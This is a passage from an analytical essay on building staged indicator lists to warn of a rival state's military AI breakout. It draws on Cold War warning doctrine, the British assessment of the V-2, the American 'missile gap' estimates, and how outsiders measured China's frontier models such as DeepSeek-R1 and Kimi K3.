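# Staged indicator lists for warning of a rival's military AI breakout

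## Indicator lists and the five stages of a military AI breakout

An indicator list sets out in advance what an observer should expect to see if a rival is preparing something dangerous. American intelligence agencies began compiling such lists in about 1948, when they feared a surprise attack by the Soviet Union. Such lists could in principle also warn of a military AI breakout, in which a rival moves rapidly from advanced AI in the laboratory to fielded forces that shift the military balance before others can respond. Nobody has observed such a breakout, so a list for one has to be based on methods developed for older threats. Much of that work was done by Cold War analysts who spent their careers watching for signs of war.

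### The vocabulary of warning

Cynthia Grabo was an intelligence analyst for the US government from 1942 to 1980. From 1950 to 1975 she was a senior researcher and writer for the Watch Committee, the interagency body that judged whether a hostile state was preparing to attack. *Anticipating Surprise* (Grabo, 2002), a shortened version of a classified handbook from the early 1970s, records what intelligence analysts had learned about warning. She knew of no earlier attempt by an analyst to record these lessons.

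She insists on distinguishing indicators from indications, which outsiders tend to mix up. An indicator is a development that an observer names in advance and expects to see if a rival is taking a given course. An indication is an observation that matches an indicator. It can be almost anything, including a photograph, a call-up of reservists, a diplomatic note, or even the absence of something that should be there.

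Take an army that would have to cross a river to attack its neighbour. "The army moves bridging equipment to the river" is an indicator, and the neighbour's analysts can write it down years ahead. A satellite photograph of pontoons on trucks near the bank is an indication. Lead time is the time between the moment when the sign could first be seen and the event itself, which here is the crossing and in a breakout would be the fielding of the new force. Suppose the pontoons become visible thirty days before the crossing. The neighbour does not have thirty days to use, because finding the sign, working out what it means and deciding what to do all take time:

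usable lead time = lead time − (time to detect + time to assess + time to decide)

If the photograph takes four days to arrive, the analysts argue over it for six and the cabinet needs another five, then fifteen days remain. A neighbour that needs three weeks to call up its reserves will be too late, even though the warning was accurate. In *The Warning Renaissance*, a study of how American intelligence officers understand their warning work, Proctor (2024) found little agreement on what "warning" means. But he counts among its basic principles that it must leave decision-makers enough time to make a decision and carry it out.

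A warning of attack is a false alarm if the army is only holding an exercise. If the army attacks and the analysts have said nothing, or spoke too late for anyone to act, that is a missed warning. The warning threshold is the strength of evidence at which a stated response begins. For example, the neighbour might decide to alert its border units as soon as it sees pontoons, but to call up its reserves only if it also sees the army issuing live ammunition. Lowering the threshold reduces missed warnings but causes more false alarms, so the right level depends on how much harm each error would do.

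Real cases can be hard to sort into these categories. Ikani (2025) argues in *Beyond the Binary* that the outcomes of warning lie on a spectrum from full success to complete failure, and the German attack on the Netherlands in 1940 supports this. Colonel Hans Oster, the deputy chief of German counterintelligence, told the Dutch nearly every date that Hitler set for the attack, from 12 November 1939 onwards. Hitler is said to have postponed it 29 times, so Oster's earlier warnings were correct about the plan but looked like false alarms once each date had passed. When he warned the Dutch a week before the real attack of 10 May 1940, they did not alert their forces.

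### How American analysts built their lists

The earliest indicator lists treated the Soviet Union, China and their allies as a single bloc. During the 1950s analysts and field commands wrote special lists for Berlin, the Taiwan Strait and Southeast Asia, mostly for their own use. From the late 1950s the agencies tried to replace these many lists with single, agreed ones, and they wrote separate lists for the Soviet Union and China after the two countries fell out. The lists grew long, and where an early version might have had "mobilisation of manpower", a later one could have a dozen or more items on that subject.

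According to Grabo, the items came from three sources. The most general came from logic and long precedent, since any state that means to attack must supply its forces, move or alert them, and give the order. Knowledge of the rival's doctrine made the items more exact. For example, if a unit's mobilisation plan has it take trucks from local businesses, analysts can watch for that. The most valuable source was the rival's conduct in a recent crisis, preferably one that ended in fighting, because when a crisis fades nobody can be sure which preparations were real. The Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in August 1968 gave Western analysts some of their best intelligence since the Second World War on how the Soviet army mobilised and supplied itself, and they used it to revise their lists.

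No state has carried out a military AI breakout, so an indicator list has to rely on logic, knowledge of the rival's doctrine and industry, and analogies with earlier weapons.

American analysts for a time sorted indicators by how early they should appear, into long-range, intermediate and short-range phases, but most of them later gave this up. Grabo concluded that judging in advance when a sign would appear was of doubtful use and could be dangerous. Some of the Soviet units that invaded Czechoslovakia on 20–21 August had mobilised and moved to the border on 7–8 May, and they stood ready there for more than three months. One regiment reportedly received its basic load of ammunition on 9 May, a step expected only in the last days before an attack, but its commanders then withdrew it. Before suppressing the Hungarian revolt in 1956, by contrast, the Soviet army made all its preparations in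 a few days. Reports also arrive late, so a sign that looks fresh may be weeks old. The analysts also removed some preparations from their lists because they were too remote from any particular war. Grabo's example is the start of a programme to build large numbers of submarines.

This experience is a problem for a staged list for military AI, which consists largely of the slow industrial signs that the Cold War analysts discarded. But their lists were meant to warn of an attack, and a shipbuilding programme is little help in judging whether an attack will come next month. A breakout list is meant to warn of a new force, and the building programme is a large part of that event. The stages also follow the order in which one activity depends on another, and they do not predict dates. Grabo's objection still partly applies, because an analyst who reads the five stages as a calendar, and relaxes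 because the rival is only at the second, will have repeated the old mistake.

She also gave weight to slow signs, especially expensive preparations such as calling up half a million reservists or starting a crash programme to produce combat aircraft or landing craft. States rarely do such things for show, because there are cheaper ways to bluff. These preparations also often give an observer time to change its own, even if the final warning of an attack fails.

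Grabo wrote that "the mere ticking off of items on an indicator list has never produced warning." Even a major crisis involves only a small fraction of the actions on a full list, and collectors can expect to see even fewer. A low count may therefore mean either that little is happening or that collectors are missing much of it. She asks analysts to distinguish a true negative indication, where someone has looked in the right place and the expected step has not occurred, from a lack of information. The phrase "we have no evidence that" misleads readers when there was little chance of getting the evidence.

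The items also differ greatly in weight. An item counts for more the less often it happens in peacetime, including in crises that did not lead to war. Full national mobilisation and the release of nuclear weapons to a field commander's authority almost never happen except before a war, so either one outweighs many ambiguous signs. Statisticians express this idea as a likelihood ratio. Instead of a score, Grabo recommends a chronology that records every odd event by the date it happened, however late the report arrived, so that steps that began at the same time appear together.

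She adds five questions about the rival's leaders. Are they committed to the goal? Can military means achieve it? Do they have the forces, or will they soon? Have their other options run out? Is the risk tolerable? The answer to all five was yes for the Soviet leaders before the invasion of Czechoslovakia. But the questions depend on the rival calculating well, so they would have been a poor guide in 1962, when the Soviet Union put missiles into Cuba at a risk that Washington rightly judged far too high.

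### China's entry into the Korean War

North Korea invaded the South in June 1950. By October, American-led United Nations forces had repelled the invasion and were driving north towards the Yalu, the river that separates Korea from China. On 3 October, the Chinese government told the Indian ambassador in Beijing that it intended to intervene. In the week before UN troops first met Chinese forces in Korea on 26 October, the American warning committee, then called the Joint Intelligence Indications Committee, went on record that it was increasingly probable that China had decided against open intervention. Its members reasoned that North Korean resistance was collapsing, that each day gave China more ground to win back, and that the best moment to intervene seemed to have passed.

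According to Grabo, hard military and political indications of a major Chinese operation accumulated over the next month, though almost nothing showed when it would begin. The Chinese had probably moved at least twice as many troops into Manchuria, on their side of the river, as most American estimates allowed. Stubborn disbelief persisted despite the evidence. Brookings' *Catastrophe on the Yalu* describes how General Charles Willoughby, the intelligence chief of the American commander Douglas MacArthur, dismissed Chinese prisoners as a few experts or advisers. In late November the Chinese attacked in mass and achieved surprise.

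Lead time was ample, since more than seven weeks passed between the message to the Indian ambassador and the main offensive. But there was almost no usable lead time, because the assessment never reached a conclusion that anyone would act on. Grabo attributes this to a reluctance to believe that China would take on American troops, a widespread expectation that it would attack Taiwan instead, unfamiliarity with the idea of a limited war, and Washington's awe of MacArthur. She also observes that the China specialists most resisted the idea of Chinese intervention. Someone later applied a formal method of updating odds to the same evidence and got odds of 3 to 1 in favour of major intervention by mid-November. Grabo thought that the analysts who had done the most thorough research would have said perhaps 5 to 1.

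She is not a neutral witness. She credits the indications method with a good record in both surprises of 1950, yet by her own account the committee responsible for applying it was wrong in October, and the North Korean attack in June had caught American intelligence without even an alert. Rose (2001), in *Two Strategic Intelligence Mistakes in Korea, 1950*, blamed intelligence for both surprises. Patton (2002), who had worked on the subject until 1952, called that article unbalanced and unjust to the analysts of the time in *A Personal Perspective*. Nobody disputes that the signs were there and did not lead to preparation.

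### The five stages

A military AI breakout would have to progress from a computer program to an armed unit, and the steps between them suggest where to look for warning. In the first stage, frontier model capability, a laboratory in the rival country trains a frontier model, a general-purpose AI model at or near the best performance of its time. In the second, automated research, AI systems take over a growing share of the work of improving AI, which speeds up progress. In the third, conversion into weapons design, military engineers use the models to design weapons that are better, cheaper or quicker to develop. In the fourth, production retooling, factories change their buildings, machines and workforce to make the new weapons in quantity. In the fifth, training and deployment, the armed forces receive the weapons, learn to fight with them and put them where they could be used.

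The table gives sample indicators for each stage, drawn from logic and industrial precedent, the most general of Grabo's sources. The right-hand column applies her test of rarity by giving an ordinary reason for the same signs.

| Stage | Sample indicators | An innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier model capability | A rival's model matches the world's best in tests that outsiders run; very large new computing centres open; a leading laboratory abruptly stops releasing its models | Commercial competition |
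| Automated research | Laboratories report that AI systems write most of their code; new models appear faster although staff and computing power grow no faster; senior researchers stop publishing | Ordinary gains in productivity, or trade secrecy |
| Conversion into weapons design | Weapons institutes publish papers or tenders on AI-aided design; AI engineers move from commercial laboratories to those institutes; new prototypes appear at much shorter intervals | Academic work that never leads to a weapon |
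| Production retooling | New halls go up at arms factories; the factories buy machine tools, engines or sensors in bulk; they recruit and house large numbers of workers | Replacement of wartime losses, or exports |
| Training and deployment | The armed forces create units for AI-enabled weapons; exercises use such weapons in large numbers; units move weapons and spare parts to forward bases | Routine modernisation, or a show of force |

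Simply counting matched indicators would be badly misleading. Any country with a thriving AI industry will match most of the first two rows through ordinary business, and a country at war will match much of the fourth. A country in both situations could match eight or nine of the fifteen indicators without any breakout. Connections between rows would be stronger evidence, for instance if a weapons institute hires engineers from a frontier laboratory and shows a prototype within months, and a factory then clears space to produce it.

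A staged list assumes that each stage requires the one before it. If that holds, an analyst who sees a factory retool for a new kind of weapon can infer that somebody designed it, even if the design work stayed hidden. A sign from an early stage also gives a long lead time, since all the later stages still lie ahead.

The same distance makes early signs weak evidence. If, for illustration, countries at each stage went on to the next half the time, only one in sixteen that built a frontier model would field the force, because four steps separate the first stage from the last (½ × ½ × ½ × ½). The true figures are unknown, but there is reason to think the steps are not automatic. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, considers what would follow if the United States or China built artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning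 AI that performs at a human level across a wide variety of tasks. It argues that a state would still have to turn the technology into wealth, power and influence, at a cost that compares well with other ways of getting them, and that this might sometimes prove unworkable.

The assumption may also be false. A rival could start in the middle of the chain by copying another country's model or using a published one. A government in a hurry could prepare its factories before the design was finished, much as the Soviet army overlapped its preparations in 1956. The CNAS study, which divides the competition over AGI into four phases, similarly allows that the phases might blur if AGI arrives gradually or out of sight. The German V-2 and the Soviet intercontinental missile offer a first test of the chain, because both programmes are over and historians know how they went.

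### Who asks for such tracking

The US government has let its institutions for strategic warning weaken since the Cold War. *Indications and Warning Methodology for Strategic Intelligence* (Kimmelman, 2017) reports that the director of national intelligence abolished the post of national intelligence officer for warning in 2011.

Interest in watching a rival's AI has nevertheless grown. The U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), part of the annual defence act, became law on 18 December 2025. It requires the Secretary of Defense to set up a steering committee under the Deputy Secretary and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whose tasks include assessing where adversaries are heading in their use of AI, in technology, operations and doctrine. A report to Congress is due by 31 January 2027. Harrigan's *Amendment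 to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), which the North Carolina congressman offered in June to the House defence bill for fiscal 2027, would create a cell in the Pentagon to monitor the progress of China and other adversaries continuously, with a classified assessment at least once a year and a database of programmes, key people, supply chains and expected dates. The department would also define tiers of AGI to guide intelligence collection, with attention to a system's ability to do military research and to produce more powerful AI, which correspond roughly to the third and second stages respectively. It is unclear whether the House adopted the amendment. In August 2026 CNAS recommended that Washington develop a technically sophisticated way to track the inputs to AGI and the key performance thresholds of frontier systems, which bears mainly on the first two stages.

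Neither section 1535 nor the amendment contains an indicator list. No government appears to have published one that covers all five stages of a rival's military AI breakout. A secret list may exist, and the steering committee's report to Congress may include a classified annex.

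## Two past cases: the German V-2 and the Soviet intercontinental missile

The V-2 was a German rocket that carried a warhead of about a ton and first struck London in September 1944. The SS-6, the Soviet Union's first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States and first flew successfully in August 1957. Both weapons went through versions of all five stages except automated research. The British received good evidence of the V-2 early but nearly dismissed it. American analysts had equally good evidence that the SS-6 worked, and from it they forecast a force of hundreds that did not appear.

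### What the Germans did and what the British saw

*The Threat From Long-Range Weapons*, a chapter of the British official history of the war, traces the V-2 to about 1930, when the German army hoped that rockets might make up for the artillery it lacked under the Treaty of Versailles. In December 1934 its engineers launched two small liquid-fuelled rockets to a height of nearly a mile and a half. In 1936 they drew up the plan for the V-2, and the army and the Luftwaffe agreed to build a research station at Peenemünde on the Baltic coast. The first full success came on 3 October 1942, when a rocket flew about 120 miles along its intended course. Production in an underground factory began in January 1944. The first strikes came about eight years after the plan and nearly two years after the first fully successful flight.

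Britain had a hint of this soon after the war began, when its naval attaché in Oslo received an anonymous letter offering a report on German weapons research. The British accepted by changing the opening words of a German-language news broadcast, as the writer had asked, and the report arrived in early November 1939. It described two kinds of German radar, mentioned experiments with rockets, and named the station at Peenemünde. Many officials suspected a German plant because they thought no single person could know so much. *The Oslo Report 1939*, a later study, argues that there were good reasons to reject the report, since its remarks on general military matters were useless or even ridiculous. But it also argues that the technical contents ruled out a deception, even given what was known at the time.

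R. V. Jones, the physicist responsible for scientific intelligence at the Air Ministry, trusted the Oslo Report. It helped him work out a German bombing aid months in advance, and the British jammed the aid on the first night the Germans relied on it. Nobody made similar use of the report's information on the rockets. The intelligence services had more urgent problems, and they heard almost nothing further about the weapon for three years.

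In late 1942 an untested agent reported trials of a long-range rocket on the Baltic coast, and other informants soon connected them with Peenemünde. In March 1943 a captured German general mentioned the rocket to another in a room the British had bugged. According to a CIA review of *The Mare's Nest*, a book about the affair, British intelligence had not taken the rocket seriously until then. In April, analysts reexamined aerial photographs of Peenemünde from spring 1942, along with some newer ones, but found nothing decisive. In June, new photographs showed objects about 38 feet long, which were the rockets.

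| Date | Indication | Months before the first strikes | British response |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1939 | The Oslo Report mentions rockets and Peenemünde | 58 | No follow-up on the rockets |
| December 1942 | An agent reports rocket trials | 21 | A search for further reports |
| March 1943 | The captured generals talk | 18 | A warning to the prime minister in April, then a ministerial inquiry |
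| June 1943 | Photographs show rockets at Peenemünde | 15 | A decision to bomb the station, and civil defence plans |

The earliest indication gave by far the most lead time but prompted the least action. It came from an unknown person and described a weapon that did not yet work. The photographs gave a quarter as much lead time, but they persuaded a committee of ministers.

### The dispute over the rocket's weight

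In April 1943 the intelligence staffs disagreed about when to raise the alarm. Jones and his colleagues at the Air Ministry wanted to learn more about the weapon first. The War Office thought the danger too grave to wait, and on 11 April it circulated a paper to the Chiefs of Staff. This early alarm led the government to appoint Duncan Sandys, a junior minister at the Ministry of Supply, to lead an inquiry. But the paper also contained a speculative description of the rocket, and the inquiry had to keep producing such descriptions for people who wanted to know what they were defending against.

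The estimates of the rocket's weight were badly wrong. The April paper described a missile 95 feet long weighing about nine and a half tons. In May, Sandys tentatively suggested 70 tons, with a warhead of up to ten tons. After the June photographs he estimated 60 to 100 tons, while Jones's report gave 40 to 80 (The National Archives, *An extract from Air Scientific Intelligence Interim Report on German Long-range Rockets*, 1943). The real rocket weighed nearly 13 tons with its fuel and warhead.

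Most of the error came from an assumption about the fuel. The V-2 burned alcohol with liquid oxygen. British experts mostly assumed it used cordite, the solid propellant they knew, though some allowed for an unknown, very powerful fuel. A rough calculation shows how assuming cordite could lead to such weights. The objects in the photographs seemed to be about 38 feet long and 7 feet across, and a cylinder of that size holds about 41 cubic metres. Filled with cordite, at around 1.6 tonnes per cubic metre, it would weigh about 66 tonnes.

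The wrong weight estimate then made good evidence seem implausible. A 60-ton rocket would be extremely hard to handle and need a huge launcher, so the British searched for large projectors near railways. The Germans could in fact launch the V-2 from a simple platform of concrete or wooden sleepers. Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, told the Defence Committee on 29 June that he could hardly believe the Germans would spend their effort on something so unwieldy. He also thought it odd that they had left the rockets in plain view at Peenemünde, and he suspected a hoax to cover some genuine weapon, possibly a flying bomb.

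Cherwell's doubts were reasonable if the rocket weighed 60 tons, and he was right that the Germans were also developing a flying bomb. But Sandys pointed out that it would be absurd for the Germans to stage a hoax that invited the British to bomb a station as valuable as Peenemünde. Jones agreed that the rocket existed. He thought the case for it was stronger than his 1940 case for the radio beams that guided German bombers, and those beams had turned out to be real. The committee decided to attack Peenemünde.

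One prisoner of war had told the British that the fuel was alcohol, but they had no reason to think him more reliable than another prisoner, who thought that the rocket might weigh 60 tons. In *Scientific Intelligence* (1947), a lecture that the CIA later reprinted, Jones argued from such cases that an expert on a technology is one more source, who reports on what the laws of nature allow and can be wrong. If the expert's opinion conflicts with the rest of the evidence, analysts should re-examine both rather than defer to the expert. In 1940 a leading authority on radio had declared the German beams impossible, which nearly got the flight that found them cancelled. Jones was defending his own profession, and his own estimate of the rocket's weight was at least three times too high. Still, he judged correctly that the rocket existed without first settling how it worked.

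### How much of the warning Britain could use

The Germans hoped to begin the bombardment at the end of 1943 or early in 1944, so the agent's report of December 1942 gave a lead time of about a year. The British took until 29 June 1943 to assess the evidence and decide, which would have left about six months of usable lead time. They ended up with more than fourteen months, mainly because the German programme fell behind.

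On the night of 17 August 1943, the Royal Air Force sent 597 aircraft to Peenemünde and lost 40 of them. The raid killed 735 people, including some senior engineers. Afterwards the Germans abandoned a plan to assemble rockets at three factories, which had been unsatisfactory anyway, and moved final assembly underground. They also moved most test launches to Blizna in occupied Poland. In the first trials there with live warheads against targets on land, so many rockets burst too early that production soon had to stop while the engineers looked for the cause. The official history gives several reasons for the delay: the raid, the failure of the original production programme, the chance destruction of a Hamburg factory that made launching vehicles, and the premature bursts. Not all the time gained was therefore due to the warning.

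The British spent part of that time on civil defence. They stockpiled shelters, equipped coastal radar stations to detect rising rockets, and planned to move 100,000 people out of London. But they had little idea how many rockets to prepare for. The Ministry of Home Security calculated that 720 rockets with ten-ton warheads, falling on London at an assumed rate of one an hour for thirty days, might in theory kill 108,000 people. Jones's report of June 1943 judged that production was probably small, and he was right, since the underground factory had not yet opened.

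### From a successful test to 500 Soviet missiles

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had successfully tested an ICBM, and in October and November it put the first two satellites into orbit. American intelligence agencies had expected the first operational Soviet ICBMs in 1960 or 1961. CIA's *Soviet ICBM and Other Ballistic Missiles* records that the agencies then changed their estimate to between mid-1958 and mid-1959.

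CIA's *The Soviet ICBM Program* (1957), a joint estimate from December of that year, forecast when Soviet ICBMs would become operational and how many there would be. The agencies defined "operational" as ten prototype missiles with trained crews at finished launching sites. They expected 100 missiles about a year after that point, and 500 within two or at most three years. They had no direct evidence that the Soviet Union was preparing to produce ICBMs in quantity and did not know which factories were involved.

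1. Four launches from the test range at Tyuratam, including the two satellites, showed that the engines worked. Another 20 to 50 test flights would make the missile accurate and reliable enough to deploy.
2. The analysts took a force of 500 missiles at 50 sites as an example. They stated that they had "selected arbitrarily" these figures.
3. They worked out what such a force would require. Factories would need 10 to 14 months to go from six or seven missiles a month to about 40, and the launching system would cost the equivalent of 2.2 to 3.5 billion dollars, depending on its design.
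4. The Soviet economy could afford this. Since the ICBM had a very high priority, they believed that the Soviet leaders would provide the resources.

The first three steps are a sound calculation of what the Soviet Union could do. The fourth turns that calculation into something close to a forecast, supported only by a judgement about Soviet priorities. The next year's estimate, *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles* (1958, since published by the State Department's Office of the Historian), repeated the figures of 100 and 500. A footnote stated that they did not represent probable Soviet requirements or stockpiles. By then the analysts had counted four to six full-range test flights.

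A CIA paper of November 1958 explained the lack of other evidence by arguing that, even if the Soviet Union was building 500 missiles, the early work in factories, at launching sites and in training would probably still be too small to detect. This was reasonable for the first year or so, but it meant that the lack of evidence could not yet count against the forecast.

### Why the forecasts stayed high

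In February 1959 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, claimed that the Soviet Union had organised mass production of ICBMs. Parkinson and Potter (1975), in *Closing the Missile Gap*, an internal CIA history, report that CIA analysts accepted this as fact in a paper that June. The rate of testing, however, suggested a slower programme. A panel of outside experts had expected 20 to 30 further flights between November 1958 and July 1959. By August there had been only 15, and the panel dropped the earlier belief in a crash programme, but it still thought that the Soviet Union might deploy 400 to 500 missiles by late 1962.

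The February 1960 estimate, *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*, forecast 140 to 200 ICBMs on launchers by mid-1961 and 350 to 450 by mid-1963. According to Parkinson and Potter, the low end assumed the output of one factory and the high end the output of two. The forecast also relied heavily on a theory of what the Soviet leaders wanted. The analysts calculated that 400 to 500 missiles on launchers in mid-1961 would very likely do severe damage to American bomber bases. They saw no sign of the crash programme needed to build that many, so they assumed that the Soviet leaders would settle for a smaller force, large enough to deter an attack or to strike first if war seemed certain.

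The US Air Force disagreed. Its intelligence chief believed that the Soviet Union wanted "decisive military superiority", and he forecast 640 missiles on launchers by mid-1963. He and the majority had the same test-range reports, and much of the gap between their forecasts came from different views of Soviet aims. Parkinson and Potter observe that the many dissenting footnotes to the next estimate, in August 1960, served the short-term interests of the service that wrote them.

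Meanwhile, nobody could find the missiles. In early 1960 a working group examined about 95 suspected launch sites, confirmed only the test range, and classed four other places as possible. Roland Inlow, who led the CIA's work on Soviet missile production, had asked American contractors what it took to deploy such weapons. He concluded that a force of 500 would need as many as half a million construction workers and many factories, which should leave many traces. Launch sites might have gone unseen because the U-2 spy plane had not covered large parts of the country, but the lack of other traces was harder to explain. On 1 May 1960 the Soviet Union shot down a U-2 on its way to photograph two of the suspected sites, and the flights ended.

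By August 1960 the agencies could not agree on a forecast, so *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965* gave three. For mid-1963 the CIA's director favoured 400 launchers, the Air Force 700, and the Army and Navy 200. The estimate acknowledged that nobody had identified an operational launching site or any troops training for one. The Army's intelligence chief objected that much of this was negative evidence, and that rejecting it as insufficient led to unrealistic overestimates. Grabo later made the same point about true negative indications. Another 1960 National Intelligence Estimate explains why the majority still believed in series production. They pointed mainly to the test flights, which had begun three years earlier, had generally succeeded, and had become more frequent since early 1959.

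### The photographs and the revised estimate

In August 1960 an American satellite returned the first usable photographs of the Soviet Union from space. In October a new Soviet missile, a smaller successor to the SS-6, exploded at the test range and killed many people. A satellite flight in December photographed an ICBM site. In early 1961 the Soviet Union began testing the new missile. In April Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for Britain and the United States, told his handlers that the missile gap was a hoax and that the Soviet ICBM programme hardly existed. In June and July improved photographs showed two ICBM complexes.

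On 21 September 1961 the agencies issued *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, which put the Soviet force at 10 to 25 launchers. They now believed that Soviet leaders had decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few of the cumbersome SS-6s and wait for a better missile. The SS-6 launched satellites well, but it was a poor weapon to keep ready because it needed a great deal of supporting equipment and extremely cold liquid fuel that crews could not keep in the missile for long.

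The table compares the forecasts with the numbers analysts established later. The August 1960 figures for mid-1961 come from the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961).

| Estimate | ICBM launchers, mid-1961 | ICBM launchers, mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| February 1960, majority | 140–200 | 350–450 |
| February 1960, Air Force | 185 | 640 |
| August 1960, CIA | 150 | 400 |
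| August 1960, Air Force | 200 | 700 |
| August 1960, Army and Navy | 50 | 200 |
| June 1961, majority | 50–100 | 150–300 |
| June 1961, Air Force | at least 120 | 550 |
| June 1961, Army and Navy | "a few" | 100–200 |
| September 1961, majority | 10–25 (in September) | 75–125 |
| September 1961, Air Force | about 50 | about 250 |
| Actual number | 4 | 91 |

The forecast of February 1960 was 35 to 50 times too high for a date only seventeen months away. The September 1961 forecast looked further ahead, to mid-1963, and the true figure fell inside its range. It was more accurate because the analysts now started from complexes they had seen and allowed for some they had not. At the high end, they assumed twelve complexes of eight launchers each, already under construction or about to begin, and added the 25 launchers that might already exist, for a total of 121. At the low end, they assumed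 eight such complexes and ten existing launchers, for a total of 74.

Soviet industry was capable of a large missile programme, as the analysts had assumed. The agencies' February 1960 forecast of 250 launchers for medium-range missiles, which could not reach the United States, was roughly right. The September 1961 estimate counted 250 to 300, most of them aimed at Europe. The agencies were wrong about the ICBM because they assumed the Soviet Union would choose to build what it could.

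The CIA's public account, *What was the Missile Gap?*, calls the American estimates "reasonable, although erroneous". That seems fair for 1957, when the tests were almost the only evidence. It seems less fair for 1960, when the estimates still gave large numbers after analysts had examined 95 places and found no operational base. The forecasts were a false alarm about the size and timing of the force, although the Soviet Union did eventually build many ICBMs.

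### What a successful test can reveal

The tests of the V-2 and the SS-6 proved that each weapon was possible but gave little evidence of how many each country would build. A country that wants four launchers and a country that wants 400 must both first get the missile to fly, so a successful test is about equally likely in either case, and its likelihood ratio as evidence for the large force over the small one is close to one. The rate of testing was somewhat more informative, and in 1959 it correctly suggested that the Soviet programme was not a crash effort. But analysts could not use it to tell a gradual build-up from a decision to wait for the next model.

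Evidence of how many launchers there were came from construction work, and its strength depended on how much of the country observers could see. Suppose, for illustration, that 144 launchers stood at 18 complexes of eight, scattered at random over the likely areas. An observer who had covered a tenth of those areas would miss every complex about 15 per cent of the time (0.9 multiplied by itself 18 times). An observer who had covered half would miss them all less than once in 250,000 times. By September 1961 the Americans believed they had good coverage of more than half. Finding few complexes would be weak evidence of a small force with a tenth of the areas covered, but almost conclusive with half covered, provided the photographs were clear enough to show the complexes.

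In both cases the stages depended on one another, since no country could fire a missile it had not designed, but they did not always follow in strict order. The Germans were already surveying launching sites in France and planning factories in 1943, while the V-2 was still unreliable. The Soviet Union built a working missile, deployed only a token force, and then went back to designing another. A staged list has to allow for overlap and for a rival that stops halfway. For military AI, a high test score or a successful prototype corresponds to the test flight.

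These two cases were chosen because their outcomes are known and the records are unusually full. Both concern missiles built by secretive states, and two cases cannot show how often a test leads to a large force or how often analysts overestimate one. A case from later in the 1960s would have shown the opposite bias. CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development* (1996) describes how American forecasts in those years underestimated the Soviet missile force, because analysts failed to recognise how much Soviet leaders would sacrifice to match or exceed American deployments.

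## Frontier model capability: DeepSeek-R1 and the Chinese models that followed

DeepSeek-R1 is a Chinese language model that works through a problem in written steps before it answers. DeepSeek, a small company in Hangzhou, released it on 20 January 2025 as an open-weight model, so anyone could download and run it. It came close to the best American models of the time. A week later Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's AI chips, lost almost $600 billion of its market value, the largest one-day loss in US stock market history according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. R1 shows how well outsiders can see the first stage, although overlooking it was not a missed warning of a breakout, because it was a commercial product.

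### What was public before R1

Much of the evidence was public. In 2023 the Chinese business press reported that High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind DeepSeek, had about 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips. DeepSeek released a coding model that November, and in February 2024 its researchers published the training method they would later use for R1. In May 2024 its cheap V2 model set off a price war among Chinese AI companies. On 20 November 2024 DeepSeek released a preview of R1 online and claimed that it matched an early version of OpenAI's comparable model on some mathematics tests.

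In late December DeepSeek published V3, the model on which it built R1, with a long technical report. Training V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a chip that Nvidia had weakened to comply with American export rules. At an assumed rental price of two dollars per chip-hour, this came to $5.576 million. The report stated that this figure left out earlier research and experiments, but many people later mistook it for the whole cost of R1.

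Two months before the release, an analyst could therefore have known about the company, its chips, its method and a working preview without secret intelligence. Outsiders could not check whether DeepSeek had more chips than it admitted. A House committee later concluded that the company had built its models at least partly on restricted American chips. Analysts who missed DeepSeek had mainly overlooked available information, but the uncertainty about its chips and true costs came from gaps in intelligence collection.

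### Did the intelligence agencies give a warning?

The claim that the intelligence agencies gave no warning rests on how surprised people were. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) quotes an article in The Cipher Brief, an intelligence news site. According to the article, senior policymakers under both Biden and Trump professed surprise, as did many leading American developers. The article cites this surprise as evidence that the agencies "had not gone beyond initial research to provide a warning."

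This is weak evidence, because officials can also be surprised when they were warned but did not read or believe the warning, as in Korea in 1950. The phrase "initial research" also suggests that somebody in the agencies was looking at DeepSeek, and any warning would probably have been secret. Ben Buchanan, who advised President Biden on AI, said on Ezra Klein's podcast in March 2025 that the White House had been watching DeepSeek since about November 2023, when it released its coding model. He was defending his own record, and he could be right about this even if nobody warned policymakers. Still, his account makes it seem unlikely that DeepSeek had gone unnoticed in government. It is not known whether, or when, an agency told policymakers what to expect.

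### The releases of 2026

Other strong Chinese models followed. In November 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models, found that Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, was the most capable Chinese model yet but still behind the leading American ones. DeepSeek previewed V4 in April 2026. Z.ai, formerly called Zhipu, released GLM-5.2 in June and announced GLM-5.3 in August.

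Moonshot's Kimi K3, released on 16 July, caused a second shock. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that American policymakers had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to twelve months behind. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that combines test results into an index, scored K3 at 57, third in the world behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 60 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 59. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* reported that K3 had fallen to ninth by September.

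K3's rank fell because four other companies had released newer models. An analyst who used "a Chinese model enters the top three" as an indicator would have recorded a match in July and lost it by September, though K3 itself had not changed. Ranks also don't show how close the scores are. In July, three points separated first place from third.

### How evaluators measure the gap

A more stable measure is the lag in months. Evaluators test a Chinese model, find the date when the best American models reached the same level, and count the months in between.

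CAISI (2026) did this for DeepSeek V4 with a method from school testing, which treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question. A model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

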